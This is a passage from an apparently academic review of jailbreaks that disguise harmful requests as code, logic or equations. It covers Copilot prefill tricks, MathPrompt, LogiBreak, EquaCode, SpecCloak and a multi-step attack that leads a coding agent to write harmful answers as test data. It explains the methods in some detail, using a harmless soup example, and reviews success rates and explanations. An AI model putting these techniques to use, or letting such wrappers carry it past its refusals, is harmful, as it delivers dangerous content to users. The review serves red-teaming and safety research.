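Two later demonstrations suggest that supplying the opening words of an answer can also overcome a refusal the assistant has already given. Nelson's article *New Jailbreaks Allow Users to Manipulate GitHub Copilot*, published on the news site Dark Reading in January 2025, described work by the security company Apex. Its researchers wrote a conversation between a user and an assistant into a code file, with the user asking for a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types. Copilot suggested a refusal as the assistant's next line. The researchers replaced it with a single word of agreement, and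 Copilot continued with the harmful answer.

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, did much the same with an assistant it does not name. The auto-complete feature refused when the file contained only the harmful question, but complied when the user also supplied the label for the first step of an answer.

Both demonstrations resemble the cheerful-agreement trick that Wei and colleagues classed under competing objectives. A chatbot user can only ask the model to begin its reply in a certain way, but someone using an editor can type the beginning of the reply, which the tool is designed to continue. That makes the trick particularly hard to prevent, although Apex and Unit 42 showed only a few examples and did not measure how often it works.

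These cases also complicate Cheng and colleagues' explanation. The opening words may have turned a coding task into a question, or made a refusal an unlikely continuation, as seems to have happened in the two demonstrations. Sorting the failed attempts into refusals and ordinary code would have helped settle which it was.

Cheng and colleagues also moved the variable-name attack from Python to Go, which raised its success rate on Amazon Q from 46.3% to 71.3%, or from 37 to 57 of the 80 requests. An increase that large is unlikely to be chance. Go had also helped CodeAttack, though not CodeMimicry. Amazon Q's safety training may have covered Go less well, or the tool may have been more likely to answer questions in a Go file for reasons unrelated to safety.

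### What GitHub and Amazon have changed

Nobody appears to have repeated Cheng and colleagues' test on a later version of either tool. The 99.4% figure therefore applies only to Copilot in 2024, and there is no good estimate of the current figure.

GitHub has since replaced the model with a custom one for inline suggestions, which it introduced in October 2025 and describes in *The road to better completions*. GitHub first trained the new model on almost 10 million code repositories in more than 600 programming languages, then on examples of filling gaps in code. Finally, it used reinforcement learning to reward suggestions that were valid, relevant and helpful. The post does not mention training the model to refuse harmful requests, though GitHub might well leave that out of a post about speed and quality.

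This training could make the old attacks harder by accident. An early version of the model earned rewards by writing too many comments, so GitHub began to penalize unnecessary ones. A harmful answer in a code file is often a long passage of ordinary English, and a model that avoids long comments might be less likely to write one. This is speculation, but it would be easy to test.

According to the application card, the model may produce only code edits and is instructed to refuse requests that may break GitHub's content policies. Filters then check its suggestions. GitHub also tests for jailbreaks when it updates the underlying model or significantly changes the training data.

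These measures are sensible, but the card gives no success rates for attacks. GitHub compares a new version's test results with those of the version in use, and people review anything that got worse. This would catch a new weakness but not one that both versions share. The restriction to code edits is also looser than it sounds, because comments and strings are part of the code and can contain any text.

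The code behind Copilot's inline suggestions in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, became open source on November 6, 2025, according to VS Code's *Open Source AI Editor* (2025). Outsiders can now see how the editor collects context, but not how the model was trained. GitHub offers little reward for reporting what Apex found. It dismissed the finding as "off-topic chat responses", and its bug bounty rules exclude Copilot conversations unrelated to programming. Under those rules, flaws in VS Code's inline suggestions should be reported to Microsoft.

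Amazon is retiring the product that Cheng and colleagues tested. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer end-of-support announcement* says that new signups ended on May 15, 2026 and that support for the editor plugins will end on April 30, 2027. Its replacement, Kiro, is an agent-based coding environment that also has inline suggestions, according to AWS's *Amazon Q Developer IDE plugins end of support*. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer Documentation* mentions automated abuse detection, which Amazon Q inherits from the service that supplies its models. This might identify a user who makes many harmful requests without preventing any particular answer. Neither AWS nor GitHub seems to have published a measurement comparable to the 2024 results.

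### Later tests of coding models and agents

Research since 2024 has mostly tested the models behind coding tools, or the agents built on them. Ouyang, Chen and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing inline completion in *Smoke and Mirrors*. They put the harmful purpose in a commit message, a programmer's short note explaining a change to a program, and used a harmless instruction to ask the model for the code for that change.

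Ouyang and colleagues tried this on seven models with three kinds of task: writing code from a description, completing a function and completing a smaller block of code. On the first, the models failed to refuse almost 80% of the time, but only about 65% of the responses contained code that matched the harmful purpose. The method also worked better than openly harmful requests on both completion tasks. But they tested the models directly, without the filters and context gathering of a commercial tool.

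Huang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Casting a SPELL*, searched for combinations of sentences that would get a model to write malware. The success rates were 83.75% on GPT-4.1, 68.12% on Qwen2.5-Coder and 19.38% on Claude 3.5. Some of the prompts also produced malicious code in Cursor, a commercial editor with a built-in AI assistant. The prompts rely more on persuasion in English than on code, so they are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks that disguise requests as code.

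In a smaller experiment in the same work, Huang and colleagues tried an older set of fixed templates, including one that asks the model to complete a function whose name openly states its harmful purpose. The templates worked only 10.63% of the time on Qwen2.5-Coder. Putting a request in a name, as Cheng and colleagues did, may therefore be less effective than it used to be, at least when a model receives it as an instruction.

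The most recent test, reported in *Refused in Chat, Written in Code* (Kumar and Maple, 2026), used a commercial product, Copilot's chat agent in VS Code. Between April and June 2026, Kumar and Maple tested the agent with two models from Anthropic (Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5) and two from Google (Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro). They tested each model on 204 harmful requests, for a total of 816 request-model pairs. The requests came from AdvBench, HarmBench and Hammurabi's Code, a collection of harmful programming tasks.

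They first typed each request into the chat, had the agent read it from a data file, and asked the agent to fix a program by adding the request and an answer to it. Each of these simple methods succeeded in only 8 of 816 cases, all of them programming tasks from Hammurabi's Code. This is the closest modern test of Cheng and colleagues' approach, and the result is encouraging, but the chat agent runs on different models from the inline suggestions and doesn't let the user begin its answer in the same way.

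The researchers then spread the task over a longer session. The agent built a program to measure how often another model gives harmful answers, using the harmful requests as test data. The user said the scores were too low and asked for worked examples to improve them, starting with harmless ones. After about six exchanges, the agent was writing its own answers to the harmful requests and storing them in the program. In the soup example, the recipe would appear as one entry in a list of test data. The attack succeeded in all 816 cases.

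Two experts confirmed that all 816 answers were specific and usable and did what the request asked. Their perfect agreement is less informative than it looks because they labelled only answers from the long sessions. Including some refusals and vague answers would have shown whether the experts could distinguish them from answers that met the standard.

Kumar and Maple attribute the result to the multi-step workflow. They cite a similar finding from JAWS-Bench, a test of coding agents, that agents become more vulnerable when they have a fuller set of project files to work with. But the long sessions, unlike the simple requests, also gave the agent a respectable reason to handle harmful material, since programmers do test models for safety. An agent might have accepted that reason in a single message, and Kumar and Maple did not look for the shortest session that would work.

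## Requests written as mathematics and logic

Mathematical wrappers restate a request as a problem in set theory, a formula in logic or an equation. The prompts also include instructions in ordinary English about what kind of solution to give, so it is hard to know how much the mathematics contributes to the jailbreak's success.

### From a sentence to a formula

*Jailbreaking Large Language Models with Symbolic Mathematics* (Bethany, Nolazco Flores and colleagues, 2024) introduced MathPrompt, the best-known method. It uses set theory to describe collections of things, abstract algebra to describe ways of combining them, and symbolic logic to express statements that are either true or false. The lentil soup request goes through four changes.

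These prompts represent the actions in a request as members of sets. For example, let $K$ be the set of all actions a cook can take, including sequences of actions. Let $L$ be the subset of actions that prepare lentils, and $S$ the subset that turn ingredients into soup.

Steps become operations, and composing operations means carrying them out one after the other. Composition is written $\circ$, so $g_1 \circ g_2$ means doing $g_1$ and then $g_2$.

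MathPrompt turns each condition into a predicate, a property that a thing either has or lacks, and defines it with a short English sentence. For example, $P(x)$ could mean "x leaves the lentils soft enough to eat", and $Q(x)$ could mean "x produces a soup".

The goal becomes a claim that something exists:

$$\exists\, g_1 \in L,\ \exists\, g_2 \in S:\quad P(g_1 \circ g_2) \land Q(g_1 \circ g_2)$$

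In words, there is an action that prepares lentils and an action that makes soup such that doing the first and then the second leaves the lentils soft and produces a soup. To prove this, the model has to come up with two such actions, and if it describes them in enough detail, it has written a recipe.

| Part of the request | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| "lentil" and "soup" | Both stay readable in the English definitions |
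| "recipe" | The word disappears, and a sequence of actions takes its place |
| "write" | The word disappears, and an instruction to prove something takes its place |
| Quantities and cooking times | The request never mentioned them, and the formula doesn't either |

The prompt still has to state its subject in English. If $P$ and $Q$ were only letters, the formula would fit countless activities, and no model could work out that it was about soup. MathPrompt therefore removes the sentence that asked for a recipe but hides much less than a cipher does.

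The claim is also very easy to prove without giving a usable recipe. A solver could let $g_1$ be "prepare the lentils" and $g_2$ be "make them into soup", state that both conditions hold, and stop. MathPrompt therefore puts an English instruction before the problem, telling the model to solve it and then give a specific real-world example. The useful details, such as quantities and cooking times, would appear in that example.

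### MathPrompt's results

An attacker doesn't need to know any mathematics to use MathPrompt. Bethany and colleagues had GPT-4o write the problems after showing it only two worked examples. They started from 120 harmful questions assembled by an earlier team, 80% from public collections such as AdvBench and the rest written by experts.

The researchers sent the problems to 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They tested two of Google's Gemini models twice, once with the default safety filter and once with it off, because Google lets developers adjust the filter. Across the resulting 13 settings, the average success rate was 73.6%, ranging from 65.8% to 87.5%. The plain questions produced harmful answers about 1% of the time.

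Google's filter had little effect on the attack's success rate. Switching it off added one success out of 120 on Gemini 1.5 Pro and nine on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Bethany and colleagues scored the responses with the classifier released with HarmBench and found 87% agreement with human judgments on 100 randomly chosen responses. A 13% error rate could move the average by several points, but it could not explain the difference between 1% and 73.6%.

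It is less clear how useful the harmful answers were. Bethany and colleagues print one GPT-4o response that the classifier counted as a success, to a question about concealing a crime. The model illustrates its solution with a short detective story that names parts of New York, as the instruction about real-world examples encouraged. Each step takes a single sentence and would be familiar to anyone who watches crime films. One response can't represent more than a thousand others, but it shows that the classifier could count an answer as a success even if it contained little useful information.

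The proof in the same response is just as weak, and the problem itself is flawed. The problem defines the actions as a group, an algebraic structure in which every element has an inverse that undoes it, but most actions, such as frying an onion, can't be undone. The problem also requires a proof that the combined action belongs to both of the original sets, which doesn't follow from the definitions. The response gives no argument for this claim, and it assumes the last condition instead of proving it.

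None of this weakens the attack, because no step depends on a theorem. The definitions must contain enough English for the model to identify the subject, and the prompt must look enough like an exercise for the model to continue. MathPrompt uses mathematics as a style of writing and depends little on the model's skill at proving things.

A more serious problem is that the experiment changed two things at once. The models received the plain questions alone, but the mathematical versions came with an instruction to solve the problem and give a real-world example. Some of the increase could therefore come from the instruction. Once a model starts to follow it, the model may go on to produce the example as part of the task, much as a model that has begun an answer tends to finish it. Bethany and colleagues ran no ablation to separate the effect of the instruction from that of the notation. Their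 second experiment, which measured how much rewriting the questions changed their meaning, doesn't separate the two effects either.

### LogiBreak and the missing control

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Jailbreak*, which they revised in 2026, did run that kind of test. Their method, LogiBreak, translates a request into first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about things, their properties and their relations. The soup request might become:

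$$\exists x\,\bigl(\mathrm{Recipe}(x) \land \mathrm{Written}(x) \land \mathrm{For}(x, \mathrm{LentilSoup})\bigr)$$

This means that something is a recipe, has been written by someone, and is for lentil soup. It is much shorter than MathPrompt's version and has no sets, composed steps or statement to prove. All the main words remain, although "lentil" and "soup" are joined into one name.

The user writes in ordinary English before and after the formula. They first say that they work on formal semantics, the study of meaning using logic, and end by asking the model to put the formula into practice, with concrete steps and examples. Without a closing instruction like this, a model could reasonably reply that the formula is true.

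Peng and colleagues designed LogiBreak to exploit mismatched generalization. The attack works only if the formula keeps the meaning of the request. To check this, they had the formulas translated back into ordinary language and compared the results with the originals using BERTScore, which measures how closely the words of two texts correspond in context. The scores ranged from 0.898 for Dutch to 0.946 for English, where 1 is a perfect match. This is an easy test, because the formulas still contain the main words of the originals.

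GPT-3.5 translated the requests into formulas, and volunteers corrected them. For each language, three doctoral students in logic or linguistics assessed whether the meaning was intact. The main experiment therefore used better formulas than a fully automatic attack would.

Even so, some of the logic is loose. One of the Japanese examples that Peng and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 describes a single object that is both an act of illegal dumping and the waste itself, as if one thing were both an act of cooking and a soup. A logician would object, but a language model infers the intended meaning from the names, as a person would.

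Peng and colleagues tested LogiBreak on Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, using the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. They allowed up to five attempts per request and used three judges. The table gives averages over the six models.

| Judge | Plain request, first attempt | Plain request, within five | LogiBreak, first attempt | LogiBreak, within five |
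|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that searches for refusal phrases | 9.7% | 17.0% | 70.0% | 84.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.5% | 2.3% | 63.7% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4 | 1.3% | 3.6% | 41.8% | 64.0% |

The measured success rate changes by 20 percentage points depending on the judge. The refusal-phrase rule is again the least reliable. In the same experiments, a Caesar cipher attack had a 100% success rate on all three models compared under this rule, but between 2% and 31% with GPT-4 as the judge. The models had failed to handle the cipher and produced largely meaningless text.

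The gap between the two model judges probably comes from their instructions. The Llama judge only classifies a response as safe or unsafe, while GPT-4 scores it from 1 to 10 and takes clarity, detail and accuracy into account. For measuring answers that would actually help someone, 64.0% seems the better estimate.

The judges disagree even more in other languages. For Japanese, the average success rate within five attempts was 95.0% according to Llama and 53.0% according to GPT-4. For Chinese, it was 66.4% according to Llama and 87.8% according to GPT-4, so neither judge is consistently stricter. Peng and colleagues attribute the high rates in Dutch and Spanish to a lack of safety training in those languages. They may be right, but the figures support this only weakly, because the judges are so inconsistent and there are no results for plain requests in those languages.

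The most informative result comes from an ablation in which Peng and colleagues replaced the formula with the plain request, keeping the opening sentence and the closing instruction. They also tested the formula without the opening sentence. The figures below are averages over five of the six models, allowing up to five attempts.

| Version | Refusal-phrase rule | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request on its own | 12% | 1% |
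| Plain request in LogiBreak's frame | 14% | 2% |
| Formula without the opening sentence | 76% | 70% |
| Formula in the full frame | 82% | 81% |

The frame raised the success rate of a plain request by only about one point. This is much better evidence that the notation is responsible for the success than anything in the MathPrompt experiment. LogiBreak's closing instruction, like MathPrompt's request for a real-world example, asks the model to turn something abstract into something concrete. If that kind of instruction were responsible, it should have helped the plain request too.

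Peng and colleagues did not test the formula without the closing instruction, so their results don't show that the notation works alone. The formula alone might well fail, since it contains no request. Most likely, the attack needs both parts, because the formula gets past the refusal and the instruction produces the content.

The translation also turns an order, "Write a recipe for lentil soup", into a statement, and a model might refuse orders more readily than statements. One could test this by replacing the formula with the English sentence "there is a written recipe for lentil soup" and keeping the rest of the prompt the same.

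The experiments come closest to testing plain-English rewording with a rival attack that puts each request in the past tense. Its success rate never exceeded 7% on JailbreakBench, where a model judged the responses, but reached 71.9% against DeepSeek-V3 on AdvBench, compared with 98.3% for LogiBreak. Rewording in plain English may therefore be enough for some requests, though a different judge could also explain the higher rate.

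Success rates also varied with the subject of the request. Peng and colleagues report rates above 80% for fraud and privacy on every model, and lower rates for adult content and expert advice. They suspect that developers have trained models harder on the categories that worry the public most. If so, the formulas did not fully hide their subjects, since a model can't be stricter about a subject it hasn't recognized. But JailbreakBench has only about ten requests per category, so these differences are only rough estimates.

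### Rewriting a request and decorating it

*Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) tested whether adding mathematical notation is enough to jailbreak a model by comparing two groups of encodings. In the first group, GPT-4.1-Mini rewrote each request as a problem in set theory, a theorem to prove in formal logic, or a problem in quantum mechanics. In the second, a fixed rule added mathematical formatting without changing the words.

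The simplest of these rules cuts a request into six pieces and presents them as a sum. The soup request has exactly six words, so $A$ would be "write", $B$ would be "a", and so on up to $F$, which would be "soup". The model has to find $Z$ in

$$A + B + C + D + E + F = Z$$

and then respond to it. The plus signs mean only that the pieces go next to each other, as when Kang and colleagues had ChatGPT join two stored texts. Another rule arranges the same six pieces as a formula for conditional probability. The third scatters ten symbols, such as ∀ and ∑, between the words of the request.

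Zhang and colleagues used 159 HarmBench requests. On average, the rewritten problems succeeded 46.3% of the time, the decorated requests 11.0% and the plain requests 10.0%. However, they tested the rewritten problems on eight models and the decorated requests on only four. The comparison is fairer on the four models that received all three versions: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 8B.

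| Encoding | Average success rate on the four models |
|---|---|
| Set theory | 60.4% |
| Formal logic | 59.4% |
| Quantum mechanics | 48.9% |
| Sum of six pieces | 15.4% |
| Scattered symbols | 10.2% |
| Plain request | 8.0% |
| Conditional probability | 7.4% |

The difference is even larger when the two are compared on equal terms, with about 56% for the rewritten problems and 11% for the decorated requests. Results on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench followed the same pattern. Adding mathematical symbols evidently does very little if the original sentence is still readable.

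With the sum, the rate rose from 12.6% to 30.2% on GPT-4o-mini but fell from 10.7% to 1.3% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The clumsy disguise may have made Claude more likely to refuse, or Claude may have misread the task. The published rates don't distinguish between these explanations.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the depth of the rewriting determines whether an attack succeeds, though they acknowledge that the rewritten problems also differ from the decorated requests in length, complexity and format. The instructions differed too. The rewritten problems came with MathPrompt's instruction to give a real-world example, while the decorated requests came with an instruction to decode the message and answer it in detail. The comparison therefore lacks the same control as Bethany and colleagues' study. LogiBreak's ablation makes it unlikely that the instruction explains most of a 45-point gap,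 but nobody has tested the decorated requests with the more successful instruction.

The quantum mechanics version turns the people and conditions in a request into states of a physical system. At least for weaker models, its lower rate seems more likely to come from the difficulty of the problems than from recognition of harmful intent. Vicuna-13B gave harmful answers to 21.4% of the quantum problems and 22.0% of the plain requests, and Zhang and colleagues say that it often failed to follow the physics. They think that models recognized the intent from the labels on the states, some of which were ordinary words. But MathPrompt defines its predicates in whole English sentences, which reveal far more than a label, and set theory still had a higher rate.

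Any unfamiliar form may work as well as mathematics. In *StructTransform*, Yoosuf, Ali and colleagues (2025) treat predicate logic as one of many "structure transformations", which change the grammar of a request but keep its meaning. Others include database queries and data formats. To test how far the idea extends, they had GPT-4o invent a formal language called Symlogix, and they put its definition in the prompt so that the target model could learn it there.

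Symlogix succeeded on 85.5% of 159 HarmBench requests against Llama 3.2 90B, with up to ten attempts per request, but on only 23.3% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which refused 72% of the attempts. Requests written in SQL, the usual language for database queries, succeeded 88.7% of the time against the same version of Claude. An unfamiliar language was therefore enough to get past Llama but not Claude, which was more vulnerable to a language it had learned well in pretraining.

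Mathematics fits that result because models also know it well. MathPrompt succeeded on 69.2% of its questions on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with one attempt each, although Bethany and colleagues used an earlier version of the model and different questions. But familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because requests in JSON, a very common data format, succeeded only 17.0% of the time on Claude. Yoosuf and colleagues suggest that JSON already appears in the collections of attacks that developers train against.

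### EquaCode and the unknown steps

The last method uses an equation for a different purpose. Liang, Huang and Chen (2025), in *EquaCode*, published in December 2025, divide a request into a person, the tools that the person has, and the steps that the person takes. The steps are the unknown:

$$B + C + x = A$$

In the soup example, $A$ is "write a recipe for lentil soup", $B$ is a cook and $C$ is a pot, a knife and a chopping board. The model has to find $x$, which is everything the cook does with these tools.

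The plus signs in EquaCode's equation mean something like "together with", and the equals sign means something like "achieves". The equation can't be solved as arithmetic, because its terms are things like a cook, a pot and a request for a recipe. The request appears whole, in plain English, as the value of $A$, so the equation doesn't hide it but gives the model a slot for its answer. In Zhang and colleagues' sum, the equation breaks up the request and the model has to put it back together.

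The equation then goes into a code template. Like CodeChameleon, Liang and colleagues used an unfinished Python class. It stores $A$, $B$ and $C$ and has an empty list for the steps, and they added comments to ask for concrete operations. The template also describes the person as someone without morals, which is role-play unrelated to the mathematics or the code.

Liang and colleagues tried each of the 520 AdvBench requests once on six models. GPT-4 scored the responses from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success. The average success rate was 78.98%, compared with 74.94% for the next-best method, FlipAttack.

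| Model | EquaCode's success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98.46% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97.12% |
| GPT-4 | 91.92% |
| GPT-4o | 87.12% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.35% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 17.88% |

The average combines very different results for the five OpenAI models and for Llama 3.1 405B, which resisted about four in five requests. Every other attack in the comparison also did badly on Llama, with FlipAttack scoring highest at 27.50% and several others scoring zero. This may mean that the model has strong safety training, as Liang and colleagues conclude, but a filter run by the company hosting it could have the same effect.

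*EquaCode* gives several other averages, some of which don't match its tables. The abstract correctly gives 91.19% for the five OpenAI models in the table and 86.98% for the original six models plus four newer ones. The introduction gives 84.95% over 12 models and 92.78% for the GPT series, and neither figure matches the published tables. The text also claims 97.62% on a group of newer models for which the table gives 98.99%, and the two lists of models differ. The 78.98% figure is the safest to use because it comes with a complete set of results and includes the model on which the attack failed.

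Liang and colleagues ran their ablation on 50 AdvBench requests, with the smaller Llama 3.1 70B in place of Llama 3.1 405B. They compared the complete attack with the equation alone, the code alone, and a version that asked in ordinary English for the same division into person, tools and steps.

| Model | English only | Equation only | Code only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2% | 42% | 66% | 94% |
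| GPT-4 Turbo | 26% | 74% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76% | 74% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 30% | 54% | 88% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 16% | 26% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 32% | 54% | 70% |
| Average | 17.3% | 44.7% | 65.7% | 87.3% |

The English version is a good control because it uses the same three-part division as the equation. On these models, writing that division as an equation raised the average by about 27 points, even though the request was still fully visible. Writing it as code raised the average by about 48 points.

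The complete attack gained 70 points on average, less than the roughly 76 points its two parts gained separately, although Liang and colleagues say the parts achieve more together than the sum of their separate effects. A sum of gains is a crude standard, because no rate can exceed 100%, and GPT-4 Turbo had already reached 98% with the code alone. But the rate for Llama 3.1 70B had plenty of room to rise, and the complete attack still gained only 70 points on that model, compared with 86 for the sum of the separate gains.

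The claim that the equation and the code together gain more than the sum of their separate gains holds clearly only for GPT-4o-mini, where the equation gained 16 points, the code 26, and the two together 74. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo were slightly above the sum, by two and three requests out of 50 respectively. On some models the two effects overlap, though adding the equation to the code usually helps.

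GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only model on which the equation did slightly worse than plain English. Liang and colleagues found that its answers merely rearranged the terms instead of listing any steps, which they attribute to weak mathematical reasoning. But rearranging the terms to isolate $x$ is what a student would do with a real equation. The attack works only if the model ignores the algebra and infers that it should write instructions.

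This ablation is in some tension with LogiBreak's. In LogiBreak's experiment, putting a technical frame around a readable request had almost no effect, while EquaCode's equation raised the average from 17% to 45% without hiding the request. The two experiments used different requests and judges, which could account for part of the difference. Unlike LogiBreak's frame, the equation also treats the harmful goal as a given fact and leaves only the steps to fill in. A model may be less likely to detect harm in a request for missing steps than in a request for the goal itself.

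An attacker can get that effect without an equation. Joo, Koh and Jung (2025), in *Harmful Prompt Laundering*, describe the harmful deed as something a person has already done and ask the model to infer how. For the soup, an attacker would write that someone has made it and ask what steps they probably took. The method succeeded on 98.8% of the AdvBench requests against GPT-4o and 97.1% against GPT-4o-mini. Both rates are higher than EquaCode's, but the two papers used different scoring scales.

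In the part of their method that Joo and colleagues call "symbolic encoding", they replace sensitive words with the numbers that computers use to represent their letters, which involves no mathematics. Their prompt also tells the model how to begin its answer, so the high rates don't come from the missing steps alone. Measuring the effect of $x$ would require asking for the same missing steps in EquaCode's equation and in an ordinary sentence about a completed act, with the rest of the prompt unchanged.

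## Why safety training misses wrapped requests

Researchers have proposed three explanations for why a model that refuses a plain request will answer the same request when it is disguised as code or mathematics. The explanations overlap, but they lead to different predictions.

According to the distance explanation, a case of mismatched generalization, the model never learned to refuse wrapped requests because programs and formulas look too different from the examples in refusal training. If so, attacks should succeed more often the less the request resembles ordinary language, as long as the model can still understand it.

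The completion explanation is that training on code gives a model a habit of finishing programs, which can outweigh its training to refuse. If so, an attack could succeed even if the harmful request is stated openly, and making the prompt look more like ordinary code should make the attack more effective.

The intent-check explanation is that a model first judges the purpose of a request, then answers if the request passes. Hiding the purpose should therefore be enough to get an answer. If someone gets the model past the check, it should answer even an undisguised request.

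### Distance from the safety data

On average, CodeAttack succeeded more often with stacks than with strings. This fits the distance explanation, although three of the eight models account for most of the difference.

Bethany and colleagues tried to measure distance for MathPrompt. They used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers (an embedding) so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then compared each harmful question with its mathematical version by cosine similarity:

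$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the two embeddings, pictured as arrows. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The average was 0.27, and Bethany and colleagues concluded that the encoding fundamentally changes how the attacked models represent a request.

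The figure can't support that conclusion, because it comes from all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small separate model, and not from any of the attacked models. It also has no baseline. A one-line question and a long problem full of set notation would probably have low similarity even if both were about something harmless, such as lentil soup. It would be more useful to know whether harmful and harmless requests still have different embeddings once both are in mathematical form.

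Bethany et al. and Peng et al. also plotted their embeddings with t-SNE, a method that reduces long lists of numbers to two dimensions while trying to keep similar items close together. In both plots, the plain and encoded requests form separate groups. This confirms that mathematics has different embeddings from English, but it is weak evidence about safety.

Bethany and colleagues call the gap a shift in meaning, while Peng and colleagues argue that the meaning stays the same and only the tokens change. The second view is more plausible because an attack succeeds only if the model recovers the original request.

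Neither team measured how far wrapped requests are from the safety training examples, which is the distance that matters most. Peng and colleagues assume from their survey of earlier datasets that logical formulas fall outside those examples. Olmo 3's safety data is public, so someone could check whether the wrapped requests that succeed against the model are further from their nearest safety example than those that fail.

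Distance probably explains part of the problem. The embeddings add little to the case for it, but there is better indirect evidence. Peng and colleagues point out that jailbreaks also tend to work better in languages with little training text, in prompts that mix languages, and in ciphers. LogiBreak's ablation also supports this explanation, because the formula mattered far more than the English around it.

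### The pull towards completing code

Ren and colleagues tested the completion explanation by putting harmless code in front of CodeAttack prompts that stored the request in a queue. The code was a quicksort program, a standard method for sorting a list. The attack's success rate rose from 32% to 42% on the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and from 36% to 54% on Claude-2.

With 50 requests, those increases are five and nine extra successes. Five could easily be due to chance, and nine is borderline. The two results are more convincing together, but they come from only one sorting program and two models.

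Requests in plain English failed every time, with or without the same sorting code. So code elsewhere in the prompt isn't enough, and the request probably has to be part of the program. The extra code also made the whole prompt look less like a safety training example, so the distance explanation predicts the same increase. Harmless prose of the same length would have been a useful control.

More recently, *SpecCloak* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewrote 104 requests for malicious programs as engineering specifications, documents that describe what a programmer should build. It also made versions with and without the words that give away the harm. The table shows how often five open models refused.

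| Model | Plain request, risk words kept | Plain request, risk words removed | Specification, risk words kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 100% | 66% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96% | 50% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 74% | 41% | 1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 38% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 55% | 9% |

Rewriting the requests as specifications lowered refusals much more than removing the risk words did, even though the specifications still contained those words. Concealment doesn't easily explain this. However, a response that isn't a refusal may still be useless. When the specifications also left out the risk words, 53 of Mistral's 104 responses were broken text.

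Chen and colleagues then looked at the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally for each token. They gave the models harmless tasks that involved implementing, copying, explaining or reviewing a function. They subtracted the average activations for explaining and reviewing from those for implementing and copying to get a direction associated with producing code. In all five models, the specifications moved the activations for harmful requests along this direction.

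In a control experiment on 16 harmless tasks, an instruction to output only code caused a large shift along the direction, while laying the task out like a specification caused almost none. The specification prompts also told the models what kind of answer to give, so the models may have responded mainly to that instruction.

Chen and colleagues tested whether activations could change a model's behaviour. They took the difference between the activations for specifications and for plain requests, then added that difference to the model's activations while it handled a plain request. Every refusal disappeared, and 71% to 100% of the new responses contained code, depending on the model.

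This evidence is weaker than it looks because a random change of the same size also removed 42 of Qwen3's 63 refusals, often by making the model produce broken text. The same control removed none of Llama 2's refusals. The change Chen and colleagues added also differs from the code-producing direction, and they say they have not established that a shift towards code causes the drop in refusals.

Their requests are for malware, so a model's tendency to write code pushes it towards the harmful answer itself. CodeAttack instead asks mostly for harmful English inside a program, so it relies on a tendency to complete whatever the program contains.

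### Checking intent before answering

Lv and colleagues tested their explanation, that a model checks a request's intent before answering, by writing the start of the model's reply themselves. They left the requests unscrambled, began each reply with agreement, and let the three Llama-2 models continue. The models gave harmful answers in 88% to 99% of cases, averaging 92%. Lv and colleagues concluded that once a model is past the intent check, it concentrates on answering, whatever the request.

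The results are reported separately for each of CodeChameleon's four decoding functions, so the rest of the wrapper apparently remained in place. The results therefore don't isolate the effect of the opening. A bigger difficulty is that the model might have recognized the harm but continued because its reply had already begun.

A later experiment suggests that this happens. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) forced four small open models to begin their replies with an agreeable opening and trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's activations whether a request is harmful. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the opening cut refusals from 100% to 3%. The harmful requests that the model answered averaged 0.975 on the probe, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests.

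The probe takes its reading at the end of the user's request, before the reply begins, so the opening could not have changed that reading. In the experiment, the model answered despite a strong internal sign of harm. If the model has an intent check, the check correctly flagged the request as harmful but did not prevent the answer.

In a version of the model without safety training, Kwon also blocked the early part of the reply from attending to the opening, which reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%. Blocking a comparable amount of attention to other text had no effect. Because this version had no refusal training to suppress, the opening seems to work mainly through the model's ordinary tendency to continue a text. Code completion may be a special case of the same tendency.

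Recognizing harm still matters when the opening commits the model less strongly to answering. With such an opening, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered 29, and the strength of the harm reading moderately predicted whether it refused. Larger models also refused more often. With the original opening, Qwen2.5-7B refused 24% of the time and Phi-3-medium, which has 14 billion parameters, refused 15% of the time.

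This looks like a conflict between a model's tendency to continue text and its tendency to refuse. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) identifies attention heads that promote each tendency. Attention heads are the components that carry information between positions in a text. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, making one to three "continuation heads" five times stronger raised the success rate of a plain-text attack on AdvBench from 16% to 54–64%. Doing the same to "safety heads" lowered it to 4–12%.

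The direction of these changes is expected, because Deng and colleagues had sorted the heads by their effect on the attack. The size of the changes is more informative, since a model has hundreds of heads. But the attack contained no code, so we don't yet know whether the same heads respond to an unfinished program.

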